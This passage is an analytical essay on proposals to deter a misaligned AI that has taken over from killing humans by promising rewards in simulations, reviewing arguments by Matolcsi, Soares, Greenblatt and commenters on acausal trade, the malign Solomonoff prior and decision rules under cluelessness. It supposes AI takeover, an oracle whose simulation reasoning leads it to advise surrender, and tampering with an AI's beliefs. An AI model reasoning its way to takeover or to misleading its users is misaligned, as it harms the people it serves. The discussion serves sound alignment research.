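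It is less clear why an AI that wanted only to survive would do this. Once it has conquered the universe, it has little use for one more planet. It has a much stronger reason to object to a demand that it hand over power, and counter-simulations already weaken that demand even when they reward every copy equally.

Soares had a different objection to using simulations on an AI that cares about its own experiences. If the AI counts every copy's experiences, he argued, then creating copies that face a bad outcome unless they comply is a threat, which a sane AI would ignore. He also observed that an AI able to run its own simulations has far more control than humans over how many of its copies are in simulations and how many are not. By his reasoning, humans should not expect to win a contest over these numbers, and an AI that cares about the outside world would not care about them anyway.

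### An oracle that gives away a planet

Two months after his proposal, Matolcsi examined a more general form of this manipulation in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing any evidence. The Solomonoff prior is named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a very general way of predicting future observations from past ones.

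The method uses every computer program whose output matches the observations so far. Each program's weight halves with every additional bit of length, so a program that is ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The prediction is a weighted average of what the programs output next. No computer could do the full calculation, but a powerful AI might approximate it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior could be malign, meaning it could favour predictions someone else had designed to mislead its user. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone in another universe was using the prior to make an important decision. They could then reproduce that person's observations somewhere in their own universe and add a false continuation that would lead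 to the decision they wanted.

The beings can influence the prior without changing the mathematics, though one commenter found this strange because a prior is a mathematical object. The weighted average already includes a program that runs their universe and reads out what they have written, and what they do determines its output. They need only a single simulation if they put it in a place that is very easy to describe. A location that takes 20 fewer bits to describe has about a million times the weight (author's arithmetic).

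Matolcsi thinks the prior is not essential to the argument, because simulators could achieve the same result by running many ordinary simulations. He illustrates this with a superintelligent oracle, an AI that only makes honest predictions about the observable results of decisions. In his example, a neighbouring alien civilization demands territory, and humanity has to choose between giving in and going to war. People ask the oracle how likely their president would be to approve of each choice ten years later.

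By any ordinary calculation, war is the better option. The humans would almost certainly win, and the aliens' demands are costly and unjust. But the oracle reasons as follows:

1. By the usual counting argument, it is probably in one of many cheap simulations that contain only an oracle and its observations.
2. Someone probably runs these simulations to influence the predictions of real oracles, and through them the decisions of real civilizations.
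3. Human values seem unusual among possible civilizations, while the aliens' values seem more common. The simulators therefore probably want the aliens to gain power.
4. They can arrange for a simulated oracle to see an approving president if the humans give in and a disapproving one if they fight.

The oracle therefore predicts that the president is more likely to approve of giving in, and the humans hand over a planet. A poor farmer who lives there asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if he existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him.

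The simulators have gained a planet in base reality by controlling what an oracle expects to see, without promising the humans anything in return. Matolcsi adds that different simulators would at least share the wish that humans hand power to an AI that works out what possible simulators value and serves those values.

### Probabilities and expected values

Matolcsi finds two mistakes in how the humans used their oracle. The first is overlooking that the oracle and the humans can have different probabilities of being in a simulation, because a simulation may contain the oracle and no one else. But correcting this would not be enough, since simulators could justify simulating everyone on Earth if that let them influence decisions about a whole universe.

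The more important mistake is to ask for a probability when the decision depends on expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for every real one, and the simulators reward surrender in all of them. The president's approval then depends almost entirely on what happens in simulations. But the humans lose a real planet only in base reality, and a simulated president's approval brings them no territory in return. If they care about planets, refusing is still better, even though they are almost certainly in a simulation (author's example).

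Matolcsi applied the same reasoning to himself. While he was writing about simulations, he thought he was probably in a small one, since simulators might be especially interested in people who think about them. He thought there was a decent chance that when he finished, he would see the words "Thanks for your work" in the sky just before someone ended the simulation. But he would have turned down a 100-dollar bet on it with a friend, because the money would be worthless if he was about to disappear.

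Matolcsi concludes that simulators can manipulate probabilities but that expected values are "not hackable in the same way". If someone recreates a person in a tiny simulation, the person's choices there matter little and should have little effect on the decision. If someone offers real resources in the outside world, he considers this a fair deal that should influence the decision.

This distinction also separates his proposal from the trick played on the oracle. Ten planets for each merciful AI would be a gain by the AI's own standards, but an image of an approving president gives the humans nothing they wanted. The distinction counts equally against Bushnaq's counter-simulations, which take little compute and change the AI's credence without offering it any resources.

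The distinction does not mean that one should always act as though the world were real. Some people argue for doing so because humans in base reality might settle the whole universe, while simulated humans might have no more than a server. In a footnote to his earlier post, Matolcsi called this argument the exact inverse of Pascal's wager, because God (here, the simulator) almost certainly exists but the stakes are higher if he does not. He did not fully accept the argument, because the simulators' universe might be so much larger than ours that even a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything within our reach.

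### Objections to the oracle argument

Several commenters on the later essay thought the oracle was too quick to conclude that its simulators favoured the aliens. One said there was no reason to expect simulators on one side more than the other. Humans who had already won the war might be running the simulation to recapture the oracle from the aliens. Matolcsi replied that complete agnosticism was not enough protection, because almost any simulator would benefit if humans handed power to an AI that served simulators in general.

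His reply explains why simulators might agree on one demand, but not why the oracle should know which side they take in a dispute over territory. Another commenter doubted that any amount of computing power would reveal the simulators' values, since beings with almost any goal could have reasons to run simulations. Matolcsi admitted he had little confidence in the oracle's conclusion about the aliens, but he still expected a superintelligent AI to learn something about the distribution of simulators' values. He thought even a little information would be enough for the argument to work.

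A critic compared the oracle to a victim of Pascal's mugging, whom anyone could talk into almost anything. People do not fall for this in practice, and the critic expected companies to train the tendency out of their AI systems long before those systems became superintelligent. But the threat in Matolcsi's story does not depend on an enormous reward with a tiny probability. His oracle gives the wrong advice because it thinks it is probably in a simulation and answers the question it was asked.

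Others blamed the design of the oracle. One called it defective because it made good predictions in simulated worlds and terrible ones in the real world, where its users needed them. Another suggested building an oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world, so that the accuracy of its predictions in simulations would not matter to that goal. The agnostic commenter added that trained AI systems learn behaviour that earned rewards in training, and devotion to a hypothetical god would not have earned any.

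Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce such an oracle and called the story mostly a fun thought experiment. He had assumed an AI that honestly reports its probabilities, which nobody knows how to build. The objection makes the story less plausible as a forecast, but his distinction still holds, because the suggested fix gives no weight to predictions in worlds that the makers do not care about.

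A commenter also objected to the mathematics, pointing out that it is very easy to misjudge how many bits it takes to describe a universe or a place within it, and so to misjudge the weights in the Solomonoff prior. The commenter did not believe that the argument applied to people, oracles or the prior, but praised Matolcsi for showing that its important steps had never depended on reliable calculations. Matolcsi's simpler version avoids counting bits, but it still requires estimates of how many simulations there are and who runs them. The commenter later reported changing their mind about Christiano's argument.

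The most serious objection was to the claim that expected values are safer than probabilities. One commenter observed that an agent has to assign credences to possible worlds before it can calculate an expected value, so using expected values doesn't avoid the problem. Matolcsi answered that there might be an objective measure of how real each world is, which humans could perhaps discover. The commenter thought choosing a measure was more like making an ethical decision, though logic and mathematics might make some options more attractive. A third participant doubted that any coherent measure existed in the most general case.

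This matters for the inequality between the humans' budget and the AI's counter-payments because *p* and 1 − *p* are weights on different outcomes. An AI that uses these weights is hard to manipulate because running more simulations cannot change how likely humans were to win. An AI that also weighted places by how easy they are to describe would be more vulnerable. A simulator could make a reward look larger by putting it in a conspicuous location, without adding any planets (author's reasoning).

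Matolcsi finds that way of weighting places very strange. He recalls a friend who accepted it and said that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe was "a great benefit to our souls", because it made the people nearby easier to point to. Another commenter replied that the hottest known objects are astronomical ones. An AI that reasoned this way would value two locations with the same amount of matter very differently, and humans and a victorious AI could both try to take advantage of that.

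Manipulation is much less attractive to an AI that values all matter equally, wherever it is. One of the last commenters argued that simulators who tried to influence our world this way would use more resources than they gained, and would probably do better to trade with us.

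## Whether simulators friendly to humans would predominate

Matolcsi argued that friendly simulators should be at least as likely as a human victory. That argument compares numbers of civilizations, but an AI that maximizes expected resources responds to how much those civilizations offer it. A civilization that would offer nothing to influence whether humans live or die has no effect on the AI's choice, however much of reality it controls.

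### Counting payments instead of civilizations

The budget inequality can be extended to include aliens. Let *s* be the share of reality that friendly civilizations control, and *w* the fraction of their resources that they would spend on rewarding AIs for mercy. Let *H* be everything that hostile civilizations would spend on rewarding the opposite, measured in the same way. If misaligned AIs really take over in a share *l* of reality, and mercy costs each of them a fraction *c* of its universe, then mercy is worthwhile when

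*s* × *w* > *H* + *l* × *c*.

The share *s* depends on how often civilizations solve alignment and how much territory they hold afterwards. The fraction *w* depends on how much these civilizations care about strangers. This form of the inequality and the calculations below that use it are the author's.

An example from the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* shows why counting civilizations can be misleading. A commenter worried that a non-human coalition might have far more to offer an AI than humans do, simply because it started millions of years earlier. He imagined that, from the Triassic onwards, 20 percent of histories end with an aligned AI built by relatives of the crocodile and only 0.01 percent with one built by humans. An AI might then find out what the crocodile's relatives want and ignore the humans.

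On these numbers, the crocodiles' heirs control 2,000 times as much as the humans. But if the humans spend a millionth of their resources on rewarding mercy and the heirs don't care either way, all the spending on this question is friendly. The AI can trade with both. However, if the heirs ever wanted humans dead, they could cancel the humans' whole offer with one part in 2 billion of their resources.

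### How much friendly civilizations control, and how much they would pay

Greenblatt guessed at *s* by supposing that evolved life, as opposed to misaligned AIs, ends up controlling about half of all resources. He reasoned that evolved species care a great deal about not being exterminated, and that many would give up a moderate amount of resources to rescue others or to insure themselves. He called the figure naive and did not derive it. He also thought his conclusion would hold with a much lower figure, such as 1 in 1,000.

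The conclusion still holds if, as he thinks, sparing humans takes very few resources. If one part in 100 million of a universe is enough to keep an AI from killing humans, then evolved life with half of all resources would have to give up one part in 50 million of what it has. With a thousandth of all resources, it would have to give up one part in 100,000. The second share is 500 times the first, though still small compared with what people give to charity today.

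Soares was willing to suppose that mostly non-human life keeps control of its surroundings about 1 percent of the time. He doubted that such life would spend even a millionth of its wealth on saving aliens in general, and expected it to focus on creatures more like itself. He was more pessimistic about humans, doubting that even 1 percent of the human histories that have split off in the last 12,000 years succeed at alignment if our own civilization fails.

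Matolcsi estimates human generosity from individuals' shares of the universe. If people alive today divided it equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. A few more than 80 would have to contribute their shares, since humans may have less than an even chance of winning and the offer to the AI should include a margin. But it is hard to believe that fewer than a few hundred people out of 8 billion would want to save their friends in another world.

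One commenter objected that giving up a small fraction of one's wealth is easy today because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person, whereas future utilitarians might value every additional galaxy as much as the last. Another said that someone who wants more worlds with humans in them could recreate the Earth at home instead of rewarding an AI elsewhere. Both objections give some people a reason to keep their planets, but they would not stop others from giving theirs up.

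### What the number 2<sup>−75</sup> means

The largest disagreement is about how often humans win. Soares explained that his figure of 75 even-odds coincidences marks the point at which the survivors become too poor to buy a star. Matolcsi had at first read it as an estimate of humanity's chances.

The coincidences are quantum events, each of which splits the world into branches. If humans need one event to go their way, they survive in half of the branches. If they need 75, they survive in 1/2<sup>75</sup> of them, or about one in 38 billion trillion. An AI that values matter equally wherever it is will discount the survivors' offer by that factor. Soares chose 75 because an entire universe discounted this much is worth about one star. If the survivors are any rarer, everything they own would be worth less than one star to the AI.

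Separately, he guessed that the real share was far below 2<sup>−75</sup> among branches whose survivors the dead would recognize as themselves. He said he had not tried to calculate it.

The share also depends on when the branches split. Soares thought 75 quantum events would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could start 50 years ago, because they could change which people were born. Someone who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching would very likely need more. His best guess was that starting in the present day would also take more than 75, though he had not thought about it in detail and expected that a good argument could change his mind.

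### Uncertainty is not the same as a share of branches

Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of winning might mean that humans win in 20 percent of the branches that start from today. They might instead mean that there is a 20 percent chance that humans win in nearly all of the branches, and an 80 percent chance that they win in almost none. The trillionth digit of pi is a simpler case of the second kind of uncertainty. A person who has not looked it up should give a 50 percent chance that it is odd, but it is the same digit in every branch.

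Soares thinks alignment is more like the digit. The facts of computer science may allow a civilization to bumble its way to an aligned AI, or they may put the task far beyond ours. People are uncertain because they don't know which is true, but next Tuesday's weather makes little difference either way. If the task is far beyond us, the branches in which we succeed could be vanishingly rare, even though a reasonable person today would put our chances at one half.

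Matolcsi found this very implausible. Over five years, he argued, a war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories while the president of El Salvador is persuaded to legalize experiments with designer babies. Many such routes to success do not depend directly on computer science. Failure would have to be extraordinarily close to inevitable for all of them to fail in every branch but one in 2<sup>75</sup>.

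He also thought Soares's career was evidence against Soares's view. If quantum luck could hardly change the outcome, neither could one researcher, and Soares would do more good by buying bednets against malaria. Greenblatt put numbers on this. Suppose Soares is 35 and the risk of takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if he had never existed. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether he was born. That event would therefore have shifted the odds by one in 10 billion, which is vastly more than 2<sup>−75</sup>. Similarly, over ten years, about ten quantum events might change the weather so that Soares avoids an illness and works an extra week, which would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion.

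Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy, because his one in 10 billion is an average over worlds where Soares's work helps a lot and worlds where it can't help at all. This is a serious gap, since the average can be that high even if the work achieves nothing in the hopeless worlds. Soares replied that in some worlds he considers plausible, the chance of success from here is indeed well above 2<sup>−75</sup>, and that those worlds make his choices worthwhile. The argument from his career therefore shows only that he can't think every plausible world is hopeless, and he never claimed that they all were. It leaves open how rare the survivors are if our world is one of the hopeless ones.

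Greenblatt's argument about people is more useful to the plan's defenders. Anyone over 50 today also exists in branches that split off 35 years ago. Their versions in those branches would care about their other selves and their other selves' children, and Greenblatt guessed that they would value them at least a tenth as much as closer copies. The survivors could then come from branches that split off early enough to have had better luck but still include people who remember the same childhood.

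### What the AI knows about its makers' chances

The distinction also matters for the young AI, which may not know how hard alignment was. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses. On the first, alignment was easy and humans win in 99 percent of branches. On the second, alignment was hopeless and they win in 2<sup>−75</sup> of them. Suppose also that every victorious civilization runs one simulation of a takeover, with a reward of ten planets. The AI's credence that it is in a friendly simulation is then 49.5 percent, so by sparing the humans it can expect to gain 4.95 planets and lose about half a planet. If it discovers that alignment was hopeless, the expected gain practically disappears.

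One commenter pointed out that an AI can't know in advance that humans were bound to fail. It has to gather evidence, for instance about how intelligent they are, and the simulators could require it to commit before it does so. Matolcsi had also suggested simulating humans who are less prepared and coordinated than the real ones. An AI with incompetent makers would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations, run by a more competent version of humanity. He also proposed tampering with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimates the humans' chances, though he was unsure whether this was ethical.

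This is a better reply to Soares than the dispute about Taiwan, but it depends on how much the AI knows by the time it takes over. An AI good enough at AI research to improve itself may already have a fair idea of how hard it is to align an AI.

Another commenter argued that even this knowledge need not end the trade. An AI that follows updateless decision theory would discount the humans' offer by their chance of winning as it looked beforehand, perhaps 15 percent, instead of by 2<sup>−75</sup>. The commenter was not sure how often misaligned AIs built on Earth would reason this way.

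### Three cases

The table shows the smallest budget that would deter the AI at three values of *p*, the share of branches in which humans win. It assumes that only humans reward mercy and that nobody rewards the opposite. The middle column is for an AI that gives up one planet. The last column is for an AI that loses a year and therefore one part in 100 million of its universe, which is Matolcsi's upper limit.

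| *p* | Budget if mercy costs one planet | Budget if mercy costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 planets | 1 part in 11 million of a universe |
| 0.001 | 999 planets | 1 part in 100,000 of a universe |
| 2<sup>−75</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets | 3.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> whole universes |

Matolcsi expects that people would quite easily agree to set aside one part in 10 million. That share barely covers a year's delay in the top row. If the victorious AIs offered counter-payments equal to the Earth's value, the required budget would double and the offer would fall short. In the second row, the survivors would have to set aside 100 times the share he expects to cover the delay, while 999 planets would be very little for a civilization with many galaxies.

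In the bottom row, the survivors don't have enough to trade for a year's delay. In exchange for a single planet, they would have to offer roughly one planet for every star in their universe, if it holds as many stars as Soares's threshold implies. That is conceivable, but it is far more than the small fraction of their wealth that Matolcsi is counting on.

What an AI gives up by sparing humans therefore matters as much as the odds. If it gives up only a planet, one part in 10 million of a universe is enough to compensate it, even when humans win in one branch in a trillion. If it loses a year, the same share is not enough once *p* drops below one in eleven. Matolcsi accepted that odds of one in a billion would make it hard to compensate an AI for a year's delay, and Greenblatt said much the same of one in 10 billion.

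### Whether survivors can tell who died

Soares's doubt that survivors could pick out the real AIs applied to the dead populations too, since many others merely could have existed.

He compared the real branches to thin, wiggly curves etched on a disk. It is easy to pick a random point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to pick only points that lie on the real curves. He also used the example of a gas released long ago from the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a typical arrangement of the gas today, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards, whereas the real one would.

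He measured the problem in bits, where each extra bit of uncertainty doubles the number of candidates. If the survivors' best guess about who died was 50 bits too vague, they would spread their resources over 2<sup>50</sup> times too many candidates. If survivors also existed in only one branch in a billion, that would add about 30 bits. The total of about 80 bits would exceed the 75-bit threshold, leaving them unable to buy a star. Soares thought the guess could easily be 1,000 bits too vague, which would make their offer worthless.

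Matolcsi replied with a thought experiment. God tells two AIs that they are the only ones in existence and that one of them is in a simulation. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it will get ten real ones. If the real AI gives up a planet, it will get nothing. The two have different goals, code and histories, but neither can tell which it is. Matolcsi expected both to give up the planet, without the simulators having to guess what the real AI was like.

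Soares replied that the trick was having God say there were only two. A real AI would reason that simulators have so many possible AIs to choose from that they would almost never pick one with exactly its own history. If the simulators had *N* bits of uncertainty, the AI should divide its credence in being simulated by 2<sup>*N*</sup>.

Matolcsi responded that the AI must apply the same discount to base reality, because it does not know which histories physics produces either. It sees that gravity has a certain strength, that its makers have two eyes and that a particular man runs the company that built it. Each of these facts is as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so none should change its credence that it is in a simulation. If evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches and then runs two simulations of a takeover, a young AI should think it has a two-thirds chance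 of being in one, whatever else it notices.

The argument went on for some time, and Matolcsi eventually offered to bet 100 dollars on what a panel of judges would decide. They never held the bet. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares conceded two points:

- The simulators' guesses need not be any vaguer than reality in a way that matters, since they could use the AIs of real species nearby as their sample.
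- Even if the guesses are much vaguer, AIs should accept the offer as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs do not differ from real ones in some predictable way. By accepting, each AI can expect to control more of reality than it would by refusing.

He called his own argument that simulators could not concentrate on AIs that were real enough "straightforwardly incorrect". He conceded nothing about how rare the survivors are, how closely failures are correlated, or who else might be bidding.

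A commenter doubted that Soares should have conceded. If physics never produces most simulated histories, an ideal reasoner in base reality could often work out that nobody would have simulated a world exactly like its own. Soares agreed that this makes it hard to fool a superintelligence, and that simulators who failed to fool one would lose most of their purchasing power. He thought this changed little, because simulators could still use real aliens. A young AI is also far from an ideal reasoner, and Matolcsi's plan requires convincing it only once.

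### Failures that happen together

If human survivors are too rare, other species might give resources to rescue humans. Greenblatt's simplest example has three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Each species would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. If they promise to rescue one another, a species dies only if all three lose control, so its risk falls from 50% to 12.5% (author's arithmetic).

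The argument depends heavily on the civilizations' fates being independent. Suppose that each of a thousand civilizations has an even chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, about 500 survive, and each can rescue one of the others. If alignment is instead either easy for all of them or impossible for all of them, then either nobody needs rescue or nobody survives to provide it, so the pool saves no one, even though each civilization's chance is still one half (author's example).

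Soares thinks the real situation, which he describes as "hypercorrelated", is close to the second case. Much of his pessimism comes from worlds in which a far more competent civilization could align an AI but Earth can't come close. Aliens who look as unprepared as Earth would probably fail for the same reason, so he thinks pooling with them would be little better than pooling with other branches of human history.

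Greenblatt accepted that takeovers were probably correlated, but not to that degree. He asked Soares to imagine all the civilizations that Soares would judge about as competent as ours, and supposed that Soares gave each an 85 percent chance of a takeover. Even in the tenth of cases where the facts about alignment are worst, Greenblatt expected more than 0.1 percent of these civilizations to keep control, which he considered easily enough to save the rest. Greenblatt himself put the chance of takeover at 35 percent and expected about 30 percent of similar civilizations to survive in the worst tenth of cases.

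At a survival rate of 0.1 percent, the second row of the table applies, and whether the survivors can easily compensate the AI depends again on whether it loses a planet or a year by showing mercy. At 30 percent, one part in 43 million of their resources would make up for even the lost year. Neither man gave more than an intuition about how correlated the failures are, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question while Earth is the only case anyone can observe.

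Soares also doubted that members of the pool would spend their resources this way. A competent civilization might get more safety by insuring against its own rogues, since it could predict quite accurately what their AI would want. It might also simulate the people who died instead of rewarding an AI for sparing them, and so keep the resources the AI would demand. If such distant copies do not feel real to the victims, he added, the AI may find the promised reward just as unreal. The AI could even use quantum coins to keep humans alive in so few branches that nobody should expect to be in one.

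In an example from Matolcsi's summary of Greenblatt's argument, one civilization in a thousand survives, the survivors offer a millionth of their resources, and an AI keeps all but a thousandth of the offer. The humans then receive a trillionth of a universe, which would be plenty for a planet. But the entire offer is a billionth of a universe, or a tenth of what Matolcsi thinks a year's delay might lose (author's comparison).

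By the end, both men thought kindness was more likely than insurance to save anyone. Greenblatt put the chance that insurance would matter at about 35 percent on his own view of the risk and 20 percent on Soares's. The commenter who defended trade based on earlier odds gave a 30 percent chance that some insurance deal would save humanity to a substantial extent, assuming nothing requiring fewer resources did. Matolcsi gave no single figure, but he considered his post a strong case against putting the chance that an AI kills literally everyone above 80 percent.

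Greenblatt returned to the subject in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), on how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published the notes with a subtitle predicting that large fractions of people will die but that literal extinction "seems unlikely". Greenblatt warned that he had not put much effort into them and that the topic was very speculative. He also set aside the possibility that we are in a simulation, calling it a huge complication, so his view that extinction is unlikely is not an estimate of how many simulators are friendly.

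### Who the buyers would be

After his concession, Soares still thought the most likely buyers were aliens in our own universe. He corrected his earlier arguments, accepting that the share acting on some kind of agreement was not vanishingly small. But he expected many others to have their own aims, and said of all the possible bidders that "your friends are few and far between among them".

He was a little more hopeful about buyers further away. If they outbid the local ones, he guessed they would be a coalition of kind aliens, perhaps including some of our surviving cousins, rather than mostly our near twins.

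Selling recordings of people does not protect their bodies, so a buyer who wants only a recording, kind or not, adds nothing to either side of the inequality. If friendly spending means payments for leaving people physically alive, Greenblatt's half of all resources is too high a starting estimate, because some of the evolved life in that half would be content with a copy. Matolcsi's human survivors are a much smaller group, but he at least has said he would pay five times as much for living people as for recordings.

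## Choosing when the simulators' preferences are unknown

An AI can use the net-gain formula only if it has some idea of how likely friendly and hostile simulators are. The arguments about who would reward mercy are far from conclusive, and the AI may conclude that it cannot estimate either probability, but it still has to decide what to do with the Earth.

### Mirror-image simulators

The AI could assume that the two credences are equal. For every simulator that might reward it for sparing humans, it can imagine another that differs only in rewarding it for killing them. If it has no more reason to believe in one than in the other, it gives both the same credence and their rewards cancel. If its credence that it is in base reality is 0.5 and one planet is at stake there, sparing humans then has an expected loss of half a planet.

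This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves states it in *Cluelessness*, a rational person gives equal credence to mutually exclusive possibilities that are "evidentially symmetric", which roughly means that the person has no more evidence for one than for another. This seems right for a coin toss. Someone who knows only that the coin has two sides should give heads a credence of one half.

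But the principle gives conflicting answers when the possibilities can be divided up in several ways. Greaves imagines someone about to take a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. Their credence that the book is red should be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the possibilities are all the colours a cover might have.

An AI has the same problem with its possible simulators. The table shows three ways to split equally, among the possibilities, a credence of 0.5 in being simulated, assuming a reward of ten planets (author's arithmetic).

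| Possible simulators | *f* | *h* | Net gain from mercy (planets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or hostile | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Human descendants who reward mercy, indifferent aliens, or indifferent victorious AIs | 0.167 | 0 | +1.17 |
| Simulators that reward mercy, killing, turning the Earth into obelisks, or turning it into a factory | 0.125 | 0.375 | −3 |

The rewards cancel in the first row only because the AI has sorted its simulators by whether they reward mercy or its opposite. It could just as reasonably sort them by who they are or by what they want built, and the principle of indifference gives it no way to choose among these groupings.

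The mirror-image argument also assumes that the two simulators in each pair are equally plausible. Human descendants might want humans alive because they remember being afraid of AI. Their mirror images would have the same ancestors and memories but would reward an AI for killing people, and it is hard to explain why they would want that.

Many philosophers have abandoned the principle of indifference altogether because of the problem with dividing up possibilities. Greaves thinks they go too far, since the problem shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Doctors and scientists rely on something like it when they start the analysis of a medical trial from a "flat" prior, which favours no answer in advance. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's estimate of their chance of being ill.

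Abandoning the principle would not help the critics of simulation deterrence either. Even if an AI has no evidence about its simulators' wishes, as the critic in the solar-collector debate argued, critics need some version of the principle to infer that the AI should consider friendly and hostile simulators equally likely.

A prior that favours simple hypotheses, which Lycan and Schlesinger hoped would break the tie between gods, counts against simulators with very elaborate demands. But it does little to separate "reward the AI if humans survive" from "reward the AI if humans die out", since each is nearly the negation of the other.

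In the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the hostile rule is one bit longer, the AI might set *f* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.1, and mercy gains half a planet in expectation. If the friendly rule is one bit longer, the two values swap and mercy loses 1.5 planets in expectation (author's arithmetic). Which rule is longer may depend on whether survival or extinction has the shorter expression in the AI's programming language. Simplicity is more useful when a hypothesis must also explain why the simulator has its preferences, but then the AI is also relying on evidence about motives.

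### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness by whether the inconclusive evidence is symmetrical. Her example of simple cluelessness, the symmetrical kind, is someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. Helping slightly changes other people's journeys and therefore which children they conceive, so a murderous dictator might be born in the 22nd century as a result. But for every way that helping could lead to the dictator, there is an equally plausible way that refusing could. These possibilities cancel out in the person's expectations, so the decision can depend on the foreseeable effects.

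Greaves does not claim that the actual effects cancel. Over the centuries, their total will probably be much larger, for better or worse, than the value of one safe crossing. Similarly, if an AI is in a simulation, its simulator may have a definite preference, and the AI could choose wrongly even if its credences are balanced.

Complex cluelessness arises when three conditions hold:

- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better.
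- There are some reasons to think the same about the other act.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves gives the example of donating to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Donors have good data on how many young children the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetric, and Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires equal credences just because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

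An AI thinking about its simulators could be clueless in both ways. A simulator that rewards killing on a whim has an exact counterpart that rewards mercy on a whim, so the AI can leave both out, as the person at the roadside can leave out the dictator. It can't leave out simulators with motives in the same way. Human survivors might reward mercy because they remember being afraid, while adult AIs might reward young ones for ignoring simulators because they want other AIs to be harder to manipulate. To compare these possibilities, the AI would have to weigh a guess about human feelings against a guess about strategy among AIs.

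The first two conditions therefore seem to hold, and the third is open to dispute. Some people have promised to reward mercy and no one in those discussions promised the opposite, which is a reason to think *f* is larger than *h*. But the AI also needs to know how much larger, because friendly simulators have to be more likely by enough to make up for the loss in base reality.

If the AI's cluelessness is complex, critics can claim only that the AI doesn't know whether the rewards favour mercy, not that the opposite rewards cancel. This resembles Duncan's modest objection to Pascal's wager, in which nobody can tell which of two gods is more probable.

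*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, the AI might not be justified in ignoring any simulators, even those that act on a whim.

### Decisions with a range of credences

Greaves considers the possibility that, instead of exact credences, a clueless person should have a set of probability assignments, none of which the evidence favors over the others. For the AI, this could mean treating *h* as a range.

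Suppose that *f* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5, and *h* could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3. The reward is ten planets, and mercy in base reality means giving up one planet. When *h* is 0.3, the three credences add up to one, which leaves zero credence for indifferent simulators. The table shows how many planets the AI can expect from each choice, not counting those it keeps either way (author's arithmetic).

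| *h* | Spare the humans | Ignore the humans | Net gain from mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

If the AI must settle on a single best guess, whether mercy is worthwhile depends on that guess. At 0.175, the middle of the range, mercy has an expected loss of a quarter of a planet, but at 0.1 it has an expected gain of half a planet. The evidence gives no special reason to choose the midpoint. Greaves acknowledges that rational people may always have to settle on exact credences, in which case cluelessness is not a distinctive problem.

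An AI that wants the best worst case compares the lowest number in each column. In the worst case, it can expect two planets from sparing the humans and one from ignoring them, so it should spare them. This result depends on the AI being sure of *f* and unsure of *h*. If *h* were fixed at 0.2 and *f* could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, sparing the humans could bring as little as half a planet, while ignoring them would always bring 2.5.

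An AI that wants to minimize regret compares how much it could lose if each choice turns out to be wrong. If it spares the humans and *h* is 0.3, it misses out on 1.5 planets. If it ignores them and *h* is 0.05, it misses out on one. It should therefore ignore the humans, even though a worst-case rule applied to the same table favours sparing them.

A more permissive rule allows any act unless some other act is better at every credence in the range. Greaves calls this the liberal criterion, and others call it the maximality rule. In the example, it allows the AI either to spare the humans or to ignore them. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that this kind of rule is hard to reconcile with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. His reason is that so much depends on indirect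 effects nobody can predict.

Under this rule, simulators neither deter nor encourage the AI, so its decision depends on other considerations. It could act on even a slight liking for humans or a slight use for the Earth's iron (author's reasoning).

Greaves also describes a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no other act is better at any credence in the range. Under this rule, neither choice in the example is permissible. On a third view, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. She finds this third view the most promising explanation of why cluelessness is so uncomfortable, but the AI would still have to act.

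A bigger reward doesn't solve the problem. If both kinds of simulator offered 1,000 planets, the net gain from mercy would lie between −100.5 and +149.5. Even if sparing the humans required no sacrifice, the net gain with the original reward would still lie between −1 and +1.5 (author's arithmetic).

A slight improvement to either option settles an ordinary tie. Greaves uses the example of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. The AI's cluelessness is different, because slightly better terms for mercy do not settle its choice.

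The AI may still be able to rule out killing people without scanning them. As long as hostile simulators want only the Earth's matter, Matolcsi's two-planet reward for preserved minds makes scanning everyone before using the planet worth 0.4 planets more than killing them without a scan, whatever the value of *h*. Even the permissive rule then forbids killing without a scan, though it still permits both scanning and full mercy. The worst-case rule favours mercy, and the regret rule favours scanning (author's arithmetic).

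### Human promises as evidence

The AI can narrow the range if it has evidence about what its simulators want. The promises in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* are meant to provide that evidence.

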